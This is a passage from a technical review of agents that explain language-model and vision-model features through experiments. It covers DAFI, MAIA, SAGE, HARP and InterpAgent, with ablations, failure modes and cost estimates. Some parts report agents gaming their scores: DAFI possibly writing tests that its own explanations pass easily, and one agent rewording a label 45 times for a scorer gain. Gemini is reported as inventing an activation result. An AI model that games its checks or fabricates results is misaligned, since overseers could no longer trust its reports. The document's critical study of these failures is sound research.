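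It's less clear that DAFI learned to explain features more accurately. Its saved advice covers which contexts to test, which intervention settings to use, and how to word a hypothesis. Some of that advice could help DAFI write hypotheses and tests that pass more easily. The features were new, but DAFI still wrote the texts that tested its own explanations.

The FIND benchmark gives cleaner evidence that experiments can help even when answers aren't selected by score. GPT-4 submitted only one description, with or without experiments, and experiments improved its descriptions of rules but not of concepts.

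### The missing control

The simplest missing control for InterpAgent would be to have the same model write five labels independently, from different samples of the activating examples. The control would use the same seven metrics to select the best of these labels and, separately, the best of the agent's five versions. A different model would then write new texts to compare the two selected labels.

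If the agent's explanation did better on the new texts, the experimental results may have helped, or any request to revise might have worked. Researchers could test this with a third group, in which the explainer revises its explanation the same number of times but never sees an activation. In a stricter version, they could show it activations from a different feature. If the explanation improves just as much with the wrong activations, the gains don't come from the experimental results.

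The closest published comparison is Li and colleagues' test on image classifiers, in which SAIA did somewhat better than the best of ten MAIA-style agents. This suggests that feedback on a finished answer can help more than nine extra attempts. But all ten MAIA-style agents ran experiments, so the comparison doesn't show how well ten one-shot answers would have done.

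## Which experimental tools matter most?

Developers usually test an agent with all its tools at once, so a good result doesn't show which tools helped. The best evidence about a single tool comes from an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace that tool and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. Comparisons between systems are weaker evidence because several things change together, and developers' impressions of what helped are weaker still.

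Ablations most clearly support giving the agent a set of activating examples to start from and a way to make new inputs to test. Saved advice from earlier investigations also brought a large gain, though only on scores the agent was trying to raise. Starting with more hypotheses made little difference. An agent that searches a database of activations did well against quite different systems, but those comparisons don't show how much its tools contributed. The evidence on saved notes, steering and the various kinds of hypothesis test comes mostly from what two developers noticed while working together.

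In earlier work, GPT-4 described FIND's concept functions much better when it started with examples, and HyVE identified circuits less often without its testing stage.

### Real and generated images in MAIA

MAIA can look up the 15 ImageNet images that most activate a neuron, generate new images and edit them. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) tested one version that could look up dataset images but not generate any, and another that could generate images but not look up the dataset. They also replaced the usual image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with DALL-E 3. These tests covered only the neurons that human experts had described, 25 in each image model.

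The table shows the average activation on new images that fit MAIA's description, followed by the average on unrelated images. A good description gives a high first number and a low second one.

| Image model | Dataset images | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

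The version with only dataset images is the most informative because it can't make images to test its hypotheses, which makes it close to a one-shot explainer that uses the same model, GPT-4V. For CLIP, its descriptions barely separated fitting images from unrelated ones, with a gap of 0.44 compared with 1.87 for the version with Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion made much less difference for the other two models, increasing the gap from 1.99 to 2.23 for ResNet-152 and from 1.85 to 2.21 for DINO.

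Rott Shaham and colleagues report that the full agent, which had both kinds of image, did better on average than either reduced version. But their table labels its columns only by image source, so it is unclear whether the agents in the last two columns could also look up dataset images. The gain from combining the two sources therefore can't be reliably calculated. The full agent's main results can't be used for the comparison, because they cover a different set of neurons.

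The test also favoured agents that generate images, because DALL-E 3 produced the test images and agents that had experimented with it had already worked with the same kind of picture. A test with real photographs would be fairer. Rott Shaham and colleagues ran one, in which people read a description and picked the matching set of ImageNet images out of four. They were right 65% to 79% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, depending on the image model, and 48% to 66% of the time with MILAN's. But the published results cover only the full agent, MILAN and the human experts, so they don't show how well the agent does without image generation.

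MAIA's developers conclude that the agent is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. The switch to DALL-E 3 supports this for ResNet-152 and CLIP, but not for DINO, where the average fell slightly. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and Stable Diffusion had trouble with requests such as "a flagpole without a flag". Some of these errors led MAIA to a wrong answer. Because the editor handled removals badly, the developers told MAIA to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie, which reduced the errors.

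The explainer's ability mattered too. Two weaker models, LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro, had the same tools but often copied the sample code from the instructions instead of designing new experiments. Both also sometimes invented results. After a test with a picture of a dog on grass, Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat on grass, an image that nobody had generated.

### MAIA against methods that run no experiments

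The developers also ran one-shot explainers on the 50 neurons from the dog-breed classifier, contrary to the earlier statement that they had not. The table shows a classifier's accuracy on the test pictures when it used only the neurons each method selected.

| Selection method | Neurons | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| MILAN | 23 | 78.6% |
| MILAN's procedure with GPT-4V | 23 | 69.0% |
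| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |

MAIA also uses GPT-4V to explain neurons, so a better model can't account for its lead of almost 15 points over the GPT-4V pipeline. However, MAIA and MILAN were given different tasks. MAIA had to decide which neurons responded to a single breed regardless of background. MILAN only wrote captions, and the researchers then selected every neuron whose caption mentioned dogs but not their surroundings, which would include neurons that respond to several breeds. Part of MAIA's lead may therefore come from being given a more useful question.

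Another comparison is less favourable to experiments. CLIP-Dissect, which runs none and labels a neuron from its activations on a fixed set of images, did about as well as MAIA on two of the three image models. On the predictive test with generated images, its labels led to average activations of 3.37 for ResNet-152 and 3.36 for CLIP, close to MAIA's 3.50 and 3.41. Activations on the unrelated images were also lower for CLIP-Dissect. MAIA was far ahead only on DINO, with 1.93 against 0.44.

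Later agents kept MAIA's main tools, but Li and colleagues let SAIA write code freely and reuse variables from earlier experiments when it uses them. *AnyBottle* includes a compact MAIA prompt that offers dataset images, image generation and editing, but not the tool that describes images without being given the hypothesis. It recommends small experiments of one to three prompts or edits, and the agent must conclude after 25 rounds. These choices show what developers find practical, which is weak evidence about accuracy.

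### Corpus texts or single tokens

DAFI can start from Neuronpedia's activating examples or from a scan of the subject model's vocabulary, one token at a time (255,994 in all). Liu and colleagues tried both on the same 100 features. The table shows percentage scores before and after refinement.

| Starting evidence | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia examples | 83.8 → 91.6 | 80.4 → 91.2 | 82.1 → 91.4 |
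| Vocabulary scan | 68.2 → 84.8 | 77.8 → 92.6 | 72.7 → 88.5 |

The scan finished about three points behind, entirely because of lower activation coverage. This is expected when the evidence leaves out context, because a list of single tokens can make a feature seem to respond to a word when it needs a particular phrase. Texts written from that description would often fail to activate the feature. But most of the initial gap closed during refinement, so a corpus seems helpful but not essential.

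The scan doesn't need an agent, because a script could run it. DAFI ran it once for all 100 features. DAFI can also design follow-up scans with other words around the token, but it did so for only five features. These follow-ups used so much computation that all the scans together took more than a pass through the corpus, although a scan for one feature usually takes much less.

Feature 3450 in layer 18, one of the five features, shows why a follow-up can be worth running. It had zero activation on every token in the first scan. DAFI then put "Despite" before each token in a random sample of 50,000. Four tokens activated the feature, so DAFI scanned the whole vocabulary with "Despite" still in front and found 39. The strongest activations were for "soundness" (9.75) and "flawless" (9.06), and "reassurance" reached 6.75. Both full scans used the same tokens, so the added "Despite" must have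 caused the activations. The final description had perfect coverage and rejection. The feature may respond to something good that a sentence is about to set aside, but Liu and colleagues treat this meaning as a hypothesis.

A scan can also reveal evidence that corpus examples lack. For feature 1830 in the same layer, Neuronpedia's 45 examples mostly showed the word "the". None contained any of the 22 tokens that activated the feature in the scan. Those tokens included "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian "nei", "nella" and "nel", which all mean "in the".

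The most specific hypothesis for this feature was Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", and it also scored 1.0 on both measures. But it leaves out "InThe", the strongest token Liu and colleagues list, which reached 40.25 compared with 21.75 for "nei". The near misses evidently didn't include the English forms. The tool produced the right evidence here, but the scoring didn't penalize a description that left out half of it.

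### Advice from earlier features

DAFI's saved advice, which includes individual repairs and general rules drawn from recurring ones, has perhaps the cleanest ablation of any tool in a language-model agent. As the advice accumulated, the pass rate rose from 58% to 92% on the same 50 test features with the same scoring. That is 17 more features, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gains were smaller on Qwen3-1.7B, where the average rating of the functional hypothesis rose only from 3.1 to 3.4 out of 5.

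It isn't clear whether the advice on running experiments or the advice on wording hypotheses helped more. Researchers could test this by giving the wording advice to a one-shot explainer, which runs no experiments, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

### SAGE's starting hypotheses

Han and colleagues varied only one part of SAGE, the number of initial hypotheses. Increasing it from five to fifteen raised predictive accuracy by only about 0.02. They suggest that five hypotheses gave too little variety, especially for polysemantic features, and that many of those beyond ten were redundant. Both explanations are plausible, but the differences are small and reported without margins of error. They also call ten the default, although they list four in the setup of their main experiments.

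SAGE's ablations did not remove the testing loop, which makes SAGE an agent. Neuronpedia's one-shot method, which SAGE was compared with, lacks the loop, but it also lacks the competing hypotheses and the reviewer. A better ablation would have SAGE write its four hypotheses as usual, then ask the reviewer to combine them into an explanation without seeing any test results. Any remaining difference from the full system would come from the tests. The vocabulary scan in DAFI, by contrast, changes the starting evidence but keeps the loop.

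### HARP: searching a database of activations

SAGE and DAFI write new texts for their tests. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) introduces HARP, an agent that can also search existing texts. HARP explains a single activation vector rather than a lasting component such as a feature. The vector is recorded while the subject model reads a text that the agent is not shown.

Its database holds 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with the 64 tokens on either side. HARP starts by retrieving the activations most similar to its target vector a and looking for a common theme in their texts. It then takes some activations with the theme and others without it, and computes a direction from the difference between their averages:

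u = (v̄₊ − v̄₋) / ‖v̄₊ − v̄₋‖

This direction serves as a linear probe, because the product u·x indicates how strongly the theme is present in any activation x. HARP removes the direction from the target,

a′ = a − (u·a)u

and searches again with a′. If texts on the theme no longer appear, HARP accepts the theme and looks for the next one. In one example, it began with music and went on to separate song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits.

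Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with two methods that require training. One reads the labels of active SAE features, and the other uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. HARP, running on the small GPT-4o-mini, found more of the main concepts than either method in summaries of bills and in Wikipedia passages. The table shows the other tasks.

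| Task and score | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept, all negatives (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a named concept, hard negatives (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering towards the concept (judge's score) | 0.20 | – | 0.02 |
| Guessing a model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding which gender a model assumes | 94% | 91% | 72% |

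The abstract says that HARP outperforms both methods at uncovering secrets, but the oracle did better on the secret words.

HARP used different tools for different tasks, which helps to show what each tool contributes. To find a secret word, it made a single search and named the most common theme, without testing any hypothesis. To detect a named concept or an assumed gender, it wrote 25 sentences in closely matched pairs, with and without the concept, and computed the direction from the subject model's activations on them. This didn't require the database. Only the search for unnamed concepts used the full loop of searching, removing a theme and searching again.

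The title's claim therefore fits some tasks better than others. On secret words, a single search came close to the oracle, and this is a one-shot method with good evidence. On concept detection, the improvement came from the matched sentences, which are counterfactual inputs, although HARP uses them to build a probe rather than to test an explanation. Balasubramanian and Feizi also note that the agent mostly followed its written instructions for each task. A fixed script that uses a language model at a few steps might do nearly as well.

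The detection scores probably overstate HARP's lead over the SAE. The benchmark takes each concept from the automatic label of an SAE feature, then tests how well that same feature detects the concept. If the label is too broad, the feature misses texts that fit it, but HARP's score doesn't suffer because HARP builds its probe from the label's wording. One-shot labelling errors may therefore explain some of the SAE's low score. The results on hard negatives also come from only 48 examples across ten concepts.

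The contents of the database mattered. At first it held so few legal documents that searches found nothing close to a bill's actual subject. After the researchers added a small set of other legal texts, HARP performed well. They made this change because of a weakness on the benchmark, and the SAE and the oracle had no comparable chance to adapt. Still, the change shows a practical advantage of searching, since a researcher can add missing material without retraining anything.

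HARP's probes can confirm that a theme is present in an activation, but they can't show that the model uses it. Balasubramanian and Feizi leave interventions on the model and tests of attention patterns to future work.

### What the Delphi-based agent used and neglected

Parkhamchuk and Payne did not remove tools from their agent one at a time, but they did describe how it used them. They found that the most useful tool was one that tests a hypothesis on new sentences in four ways:

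- positive tests, with sentences that should activate the feature;
- negative tests, with sentences that should not;
- contrastive pairs, in which only the supposed trigger changes;
- "break tests", with unusual cases written to prove the hypothesis wrong.

For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent tested this with sentences about music videos, which should have activated the feature if the word alone were enough. The results suggested that the feature responds to recorded evidence instead. A positive test would not have ruled out the broader explanation as directly.

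The ablations are consistent with this impression, since all four tests create new inputs. The tests' overall benefit to the explanations is hard to judge, because the agent only matched Delphi's scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found that the agent focused less narrowly on the strongest examples when given weaker activations, random texts and similar texts that left the feature inactive. A one-shot explainer could receive all of these in its prompt.

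The agent tended to forget early findings in runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, so Parkhamchuk and Payne let it save findings along the way and retrieve them at the end. They say this consistently improved the result, but they give no figures. A stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might need the notes less.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also considered giving the agent a programming notebook with full access to the SAE, but chose a fixed set of tools because these were cheaper and left a more readable record. MAIA and SAIA write their own programs, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same components.

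The agent rarely used steering, even though its developers had included it to find features best explained by their effect on the output. The developers estimate that about 15% of the features they examined were of this kind. The tool searched for a suitable steering strength by comparing the model's predictions with and without the intervention. The best values were around 2 to 3, and higher ones produced gibberish.

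Parkhamchuk and Payne say the agent neglected steering because nothing it learned that way could raise its detection or fuzzing score. DAFI, which has to pass an Output score, intervenes on every feature. The Delphi-based agent's record is therefore poor evidence against steering. To find out how much steering helps, researchers would have to score the same agent on output-side explanations with and without the tool.

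## For which components do experiments help, and when do they do harm?

Experiments seem to help most when an explanation is nearly right but leaves out a condition that a new text can reveal, such as the language a phrase must be in. They add little when the first explanation is already accurate, as the input-side explanations were for at least half of the features in DAFI's tests. When a component has no single meaning, more experiments can make the explanation worse unless the agent can give more than one answer.

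### Features that look uninterpretable

Some SAE features make no sense to people who read their activating examples. In *Multi-Shot AutoInterp*, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) ask whether such features are beyond human understanding or just hard to explain in a single attempt. Their agents form hypotheses about a feature, test them on new text, and revise them using the measured activations. On hard-to-interpret features, the agents' explanations had 7.7% higher prediction accuracy than those of existing automated methods.

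One feature that had puzzled the researchers turned out to activate on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. A one-shot explainer could easily miss this, because the active tokens don't have to share a word or a topic. An agent can test this by writing two passages with almost the same vocabulary, only one of which draws a parallel, and comparing the feature's activations.

Maher and colleagues conclude that features once thought uninterpretable may simply not suit one-shot explanation, and they raise their estimate of how many features people could understand. The average gain supports this only modestly. If one-shot explanations of difficult features were right 60% of the time on a test where guessing gives 50%, a 7.7% improvement would raise that to about 65%, or to 68% if the figure means percentage points. The explanations would still miss much of what the features do. The parallelism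 example is better evidence that an opaque feature can become clear, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

The way researchers choose difficult features can also produce a gain by itself. If they take the tenth of features with the lowest one-shot scores, some will be there because of an unlucky explanation or unlucky test texts. A second one-shot attempt would then score higher on average. If true scores vary between features with a standard deviation of τ, luck adds a standard deviation of σ, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected rise is

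rise = 1.75 × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With τ at 10 points and σ at 5, scores would rise by nearly four points without any experiments. Researchers can avoid this problem by picking the features with one set of one-shot scores, then comparing the agent with a fresh one-shot explanation.

### How often refinement changed DAFI's explanations

DAFI's results cover a general sample of 250 Gemma-2-2B features, both easy and difficult. The table shows how many features had a higher, unchanged or lower score after refinement. The first row scores each feature by the lower of its activation coverage and boundary rejection.

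| Score | Rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker input score | 88 | 161 | 1 |
| Output score | 174 | 63 | 13 |
| Functional rating | 138 | 96 | 16 |

Most of the 161 unchanged features passed the input test from the start. At least 215 features passed it by the end, but the weaker score rose for only 88 features and fell for one. So at least 126 of the unchanged features must have passed with their initial scores, and at most 35 can have failed. DAFI had far more to improve on the output side, where first attempts were usually poor.

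Most runs ended within two rounds. Fifty of the 250 features never passed all three tests. Only eight features reached the limit of ten rounds, so DAFI must have stopped early on at least 42 of those 50 because it was no longer making progress.

The benefit also varied by layer. For each layer of 50 features, the table gives the Input score (calculated from the layer's average coverage and rejection), the functional rating out of 5, and the share of features that passed every test.

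| Layer | Input score | Functional rating | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.8% → 96.0% | 2.92 → 3.94 | 10% → 84% |
| 6 | 81.5% → 93.6% | 2.72 → 3.86 | 6% → 74% |
| 12 | 82.2% → 92.3% | 2.94 → 3.92 | 6% → 74% |
| 18 | 80.2% → 90.6% | 2.62 → 3.94 | 4% → 78% |
| 24 | 79.5% → 94.0% | 3.68 → 4.28 | 14% → 90% |

According to Liu and colleagues, layer-0 features often respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. These patterns are usually obvious from the activating examples, so refinement added only about three points to the Input score, compared with more than 14 at layer 24. Most of the layer-24 gain came from boundary rejection, which rose from 0.74 to 0.94, so the first hypotheses had often put the boundary in the wrong place. Retries probably inflate all of these gains, as they do DAFI's overall scores.

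Depth is not a reliable guide in other models, however. In Qwen3-1.7B, DAFI's explanations had an activation coverage of 0.78 at layer 0, 0.54 at layer 7 and 0.90 at layer 27, with 20 features in each layer. Saved advice from the Gemma features raised the layer-7 figure only to 0.57. Something about the layer-7 features, or about the texts DAFI wrote for them, kept coverage low despite both the experiments and the advice.

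InterpAgent's results on neurons suggest that the difficulty may lie in writing the tests. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran its test-and-revise loop on 14 neurons in a small transformer trained on Python code. Almost all of the transformer's weights are zero, which makes its neurons unusually easy to interpret. On average, the explanations correctly predicted the neurons' activity on 75% of new texts. Accuracy was between 94% and 100% for neurons that respond to try/except blocks, import statements and function calls, which have unmistakable keywords or symbols. It was 69% for a neuron that responds to class definitions. Neurons for return statements and numeric operations were also harder to explain, because they depend more on context and the language model's test texts didn't capture them well. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report no one-shot baseline for these neurons, so the results don't show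 how much testing improved the explanations.

### Features tied to one token and features spread over many

Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted their 27 features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. A feature active almost entirely on "the" would have a concentration near 1. The scores in the table average detection, fuzzing and embedding similarity, and the last column averages the best score for each feature.

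| Class | Token concentration | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| Moderate | 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Broad | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Diffuse | below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

Every method scored lower on diffuse features than on narrow ones. The agent was two points ahead of Delphi on narrow features, four points behind on moderate ones, and two behind in each of the other classes. The table therefore doesn't support Parkhamchuk and Payne's claim that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse.

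The agent led only on the narrow features, at the top of the table. If experiments help most with difficult features, as the results from Maher and colleagues suggest, it should have done best at the bottom. Its average on the five narrow features equals the average of the best scores, so it must have had the top score, or nearly so, on all five. That would leave it only about eight wins among the other 22 features. But five wins out of five would happen by chance about once in 32 tries, so one such streak among four classes isn't very surprising. The scores also favour short, simple rules, which are easier to write for narrow features.

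A feature can be active on many tokens and still have a simple explanation. The label "month names in temporal contexts" covers twelve different names, yet it scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing. "Function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68%. Words such as "of" and "the" appear in nearly every English sentence, so the second label gives a judge almost no basis for deciding where the feature is active. How concentrated a feature's activity is on a few tokens doesn't distinguish these two cases, so an agent can't use it to predict whether further tests are likely to find a simple rule.

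Parkhamchuk and Payne found that weaker activations make up more than 98% of a feature's activations and look much noisier than the top examples. A pattern that seems clear in the top examples may therefore describe only a small part of what the feature does. An agent can investigate the weaker activations, which sometimes helps. For one feature, the agent noticed a pattern involving paragraph breaks, while Delphi had listed tokens exhaustively. For other features, the weaker activations may contain no pattern that a sentence could describe.

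### When one label is the wrong kind of answer

Even sound experiments can lead to a worse explanation when a component is polysemantic. Suppose a neuron responds to French text and, separately, to prices. An agent that starts with the label "French text" will find that a control sentence about prices also activates the neuron. If it can give only one label, it can't report the two triggers separately, and it may change its hypothesis to "French commerce", which is worse than the label it started with.

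Developers have changed the form of the explanation to handle components with several meanings. *NeuronScope* first separates a neuron's activations into distinct meanings and then refines the explanations. SAGE's multi-part explanations and the component format in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* serve the same purpose. InterpAgent gives a single label by default but flags a feature as polysemantic if two labels with different meanings both score well and each beats the other on at least one metric.

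InterpAgent's French-phrasing feature is one of two cases that show the difference. Its first label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and texts written from that label activated the feature no more than the controls did. The first two revisions mentioned informal French, and both had effect sizes (Cohen's d) above 2. All four revisions mentioned French, so InterpAgent treated the feature as having one meaning. The first label had lacked one condition, informal French, which the first revision added.

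For the second feature, InterpAgent never settled between "coding snippets and equations" and the one-shot label about medical research. The code label had a much larger effect size on measured activations (13.07 against 0.99), but the medical label did better when a language model rated how well each label fitted the top examples. This disagreement could mean that the medical label is plausible but wrong.

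The first revision is better evidence that the feature has two meanings. It described hyphenated or compound terms in pharmacology and geometry and had an effect size of 8.54, so two quite different kinds of text activated the feature strongly. But code, equations and hyphenated scientific terms all contain many unusual strings and symbols, and the feature might respond to those. An agent could test this by putting hyphenated compounds into a recipe and describing a drug trial in plain words.

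The code label came from a separate part of InterpAgent, which searches for features by comparing activations across groups of prompts. The revisions would not have found it. All four stayed with scientific vocabulary, even though revisions are supposed to differ from earlier attempts. For features like this one, a hypothesis from an independent source may be more useful than another round of revision.

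An SAE sometimes splits one concept between two features with no clear conceptual line between them, which *DECODE* (2026) calls "incoherent splitting". Imagine two features that each respond to about half of all mentions of dogs, with no pattern to which half. "Dogs" is too broad a label for either feature, and any narrower label is wrong. An agent that keeps looking for the missing condition may find one that fits a handful of test texts only by chance. It would do better to run the same texts through both features and report the overlap. People are unlikely to catch many of these cases, since they typically inspect around a hundred features from dictionaries of 16,384 or more, according to *DECODE*.

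### How investigations go wrong

Agents can also end up with a bad explanation of a component that has a good one, and the transcript often shows how. One warning sign is a series of test texts that all fit the current hypothesis. If they all activate the feature, the hypothesis isn't too broad, at least for texts like those, but it could still be too narrow. To find out, the agent has to test texts that the hypothesis excludes.

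Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent negative tests and "break tests" for this purpose, and had it check at the end of each run whether the explanation held across subject areas and at weaker activations. These steps didn't fully solve the problem. When the agent's explanations were wrong, they tended to be too specific, whereas Delphi's tended to be vague but roughly right. InterpAgent addresses the problem with a stopping rule that doesn't count an explanation as settled while new control texts keep producing counterexamples.

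The same agent sometimes refined a correct explanation into a worse one. DAFI guards against this by keeping the hypotheses from its best round. If a repair improves one score but lowers another, DAFI returns to the best earlier version and either tries a different kind of repair or stops. It keeps or discards the input, output and functional hypotheses together, so one score can still fall when the set improves. This may explain some of the 13 lower Output scores and 16 lower functional ratings.

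Keeping the highest-scoring explanation works only if better explanations score higher. InterpAgent's scores differed widely between French labels that meant nearly the same thing, so an unlucky set of texts could lead an agent to discard a good explanation. For the Delphi-based agent, whose scorer penalised qualifications, going back to the highest-scoring label might have restored a simpler and less accurate one.

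Early findings can get lost in long investigations. Saved notes helped Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent keep track of them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando instead keep each context short by having separate agents find features and explain them. Liu and colleagues told Claude Code to log after each round what it had changed, why, and what it concluded, so that it wouldn't repeat failed attempts. Without a budget limit, it averaged 194 turns per feature, and 19 of its 25 features passed every test. A long investigation can therefore still end well, although nobody measured how much the log contributed.

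The most visible failure is the run in which that agent reworded its description 45 times in pursuit of a two-point gain. In a transcript, this appears as a long series of calls to the scorer with no new activations in between. The human experts also scored badly on this feature, so perhaps no short description would have done well. The agent had already suspected that the feature was polysemantic, and reporting two theories side by side might have been more useful than rewording one of them again.

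InterpAgent tries to prevent this by requiring each revision to differ from earlier ones in both meaning and structure. DAFI changes its approach or stops when its scores no longer improve. Neither project tested its system without its rule, so it's hard to say how well the rules work. It would be even simpler to limit scorer calls or to require a new experiment before each one.

### How much depends on the explainer model

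Stronger explainer models generally gain more from experiments. In FIND, experiments greatly improved GPT-4's descriptions of rules but did little for the Llama models. HyVE's testing stage helped Gemini 3.1 Pro the most, and InterpAgent's revisions beat the first answer more often with Claude 4 Sonnet than with GPT-4o mini. All three compared each model with its own untested or first answer, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect stronger models writing better labels.

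Marin-Llobet and Ferrando suggest that the quality of an explanation depends on how well the model can write informative tests, and that these tests are hardest to write for abstract or context-dependent features. A weak model may therefore fail on the features whose one-shot explanations most need improvement.

The procedure also matters. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DAFI and Claude Code both used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When Claude Code had a budget for little more than one round, only two of its 25 features (8%) passed every test, the same share as for DAFI before refinement. With no budget limit, the share rose to 76%, close to DAFI's 80%. The same model's results thus depended mainly on whether it could review its failures and try again, though more attempts also make it more likely that a feature passes by chance.

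Using a stronger model would not necessarily fix the problem of a bad incentive. With the scorer that Parkhamchuk and Payne used, a stronger model might just find the high-scoring wording sooner.

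## What does an agent cost per explained component?

An agent's explanation of one feature has cost from less than a cent to almost two dollars, while a one-shot label costs about 0.02 cents. Most of this spread comes from how often the agent calls its explainer model and how much text it re-reads each time. The cost hardly matters for ten features. For a whole dictionary, it makes more sense to give every feature a one-shot label and send an agent only to the features whose labels score poorly on a cheap test.

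### The published figures

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the first two rows of the table on the same 26 features. The last five rows come from Liu and colleagues, who counted tokens but not dollars.

| Method | Tokens per feature | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot label | 727 | $0.0002 | One call to GPT-4o mini |
| InterpAgent | 16,867 | $0.0061 | 13 calls to GPT-4o mini |
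| Delphi-based agent | 60,000–350,000 in long runs | $0.39–$1.70 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Token Change | 4,840 | – | One output-side description |
| DAFI | 758,000 | – | Three linked explanations |
| SAGE | 796,000 | – | One input-side explanation |
| Claude Code, restricted | 3,082,000 | – | Same task as DAFI, little more than one round |
| Claude Code, unrestricted | 13,296,000 | – | Same task as DAFI, up to ten rounds |

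InterpAgent's figure is probably too low for the full system. The 13 calls appear to consist of one for the first label and three in each of four rounds, where the agent writes test texts, criticises the explanation and revises it. That leaves no calls for scoring. Four of the seven metrics need a language model, so scoring all five versions of the explanation would take at least 20 more calls, even if each metric needed only one call per version.

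Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also project InterpAgent's cost for larger models, up to $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4. These projections look low too, since the same table lists $0.0019 for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the cost they measured. At the listed prices, the measured cost corresponds to about 8,900 input tokens and 7,900 output tokens, and the projection to about 9,100 and 800. The projection seems to leave out most of the output tokens. Output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens for every model in the table, so the same correction would raise the GPT-5.4 figure to about $0.41.

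The Delphi-based agent's cost is harder to reconstruct. Anthropic lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so 60,000 tokens would cost at most $0.30. If the cheapest runs were also the shortest, Parkhamchuk and Payne must have paid for more tokens than run length suggests. The extra tokens could come from re-reading or from the scorer. According to Paulo and colleagues, a detection score on 100 texts takes about 17,000 input tokens. At that rate, checking the 45 rewordings in the agent's worst run would have cost about $0.82, nearly half of the highest reported cost.

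### Why the token counts differ so much

An agent that keeps one long conversation sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. InterpAgent mostly avoids this and averages about 1,300 tokens per call. Han and colleagues report that SAGE used 26,500 tokens per turn with ten starting hypotheses and 31,500 with fifteen. Unrestricted Claude Code averaged 194 turns per feature and about 68,500 tokens per turn.

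If a conversation grows by g tokens per turn and the model re-reads all of it, then after n turns it has processed

total tokens = g · n(n + 1) / 2

With 194 turns, the total reaches 13.3 million tokens if g is only about 700. The conversation itself would contain about 136,000 tokens, and the other 99% of the total would be repeats.

Providers charge much less for input they have recently stored, so token counts exaggerate differences in cost. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists off-peak prices for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model behind both DAFI and Claude Code in these tests. A million tokens cost $0.66 for new input, $0.022 for stored input and $1.98 for output. Claude Code's 13.3 million tokens would cost $8.78 if they were all new input, but only about $0.38 if 99% were stored input. DAFI's 758,000 tokens would cost between $0.02 and $0.50 as input, depending on how many were stored, which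 Liu and colleagues don't report. Claude Code used almost 18 times as many tokens as DAFI, but its bill may have been only a few times larger.

Repeated input is even cheaper on some newer models. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for it on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its *Flagship models* price list, and Anthropic charges a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Long investigations with these models therefore cost less than you would expect from their token counts, as long as the agent's history stays in the provider's cache.

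A tight budget can increase the number of tokens used per success. Restricted Claude Code used 77 million tokens on 25 features and only two passed every test, or 38.5 million tokens per success. Without the limit, it used 332 million tokens and 19 passed, or 17.5 million per success. Token use in the unlimited runs varied widely, with a median of 8.7 million per feature and a maximum of 52.9 million, so a generous cap on each feature could save many tokens without stopping most investigations early.

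### Running the subject model

The figures so far cover only the cost of the explainer. Finding out what activates each feature also requires running the subject model, and the cheapest way to do this depends on the number of features.

Neuronpedia's corpus for Gemma-2-2B has 36,864 texts of 128 tokens, so one pass takes 4.72 million input positions (tokens that the subject model reads). The pass serves every feature at once. DAFI's vocabulary scan, which tests tokens one at a time, takes 0.51 million positions and also serves every feature. But the agent sometimes orders follow-up scans for a single feature, and over 100 features these came to 8.27 million positions. On average, then, the cost for n features is

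positions = 511,988 + 82,742 × n

Scanning for one feature takes 87.4% fewer positions than a pass through Neuronpedia's corpus, but scanning for 100 features takes 86.2% more. The two methods take the same number of positions at about 51 features, or at about 356 if the alternative is the 30-million-token collection that Parkhamchuk and Payne used. Scanning for all 16,384 features in a dictionary would take 1.36 billion positions, equivalent to 287 passes through Neuronpedia's corpus.

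Most of that expense is avoidable. Only five of the 100 features needed follow-up scans, but each scan recorded activations only for the feature that prompted it. Liu and colleagues suggest a shared service that would record activations for all the features under study in every scan.

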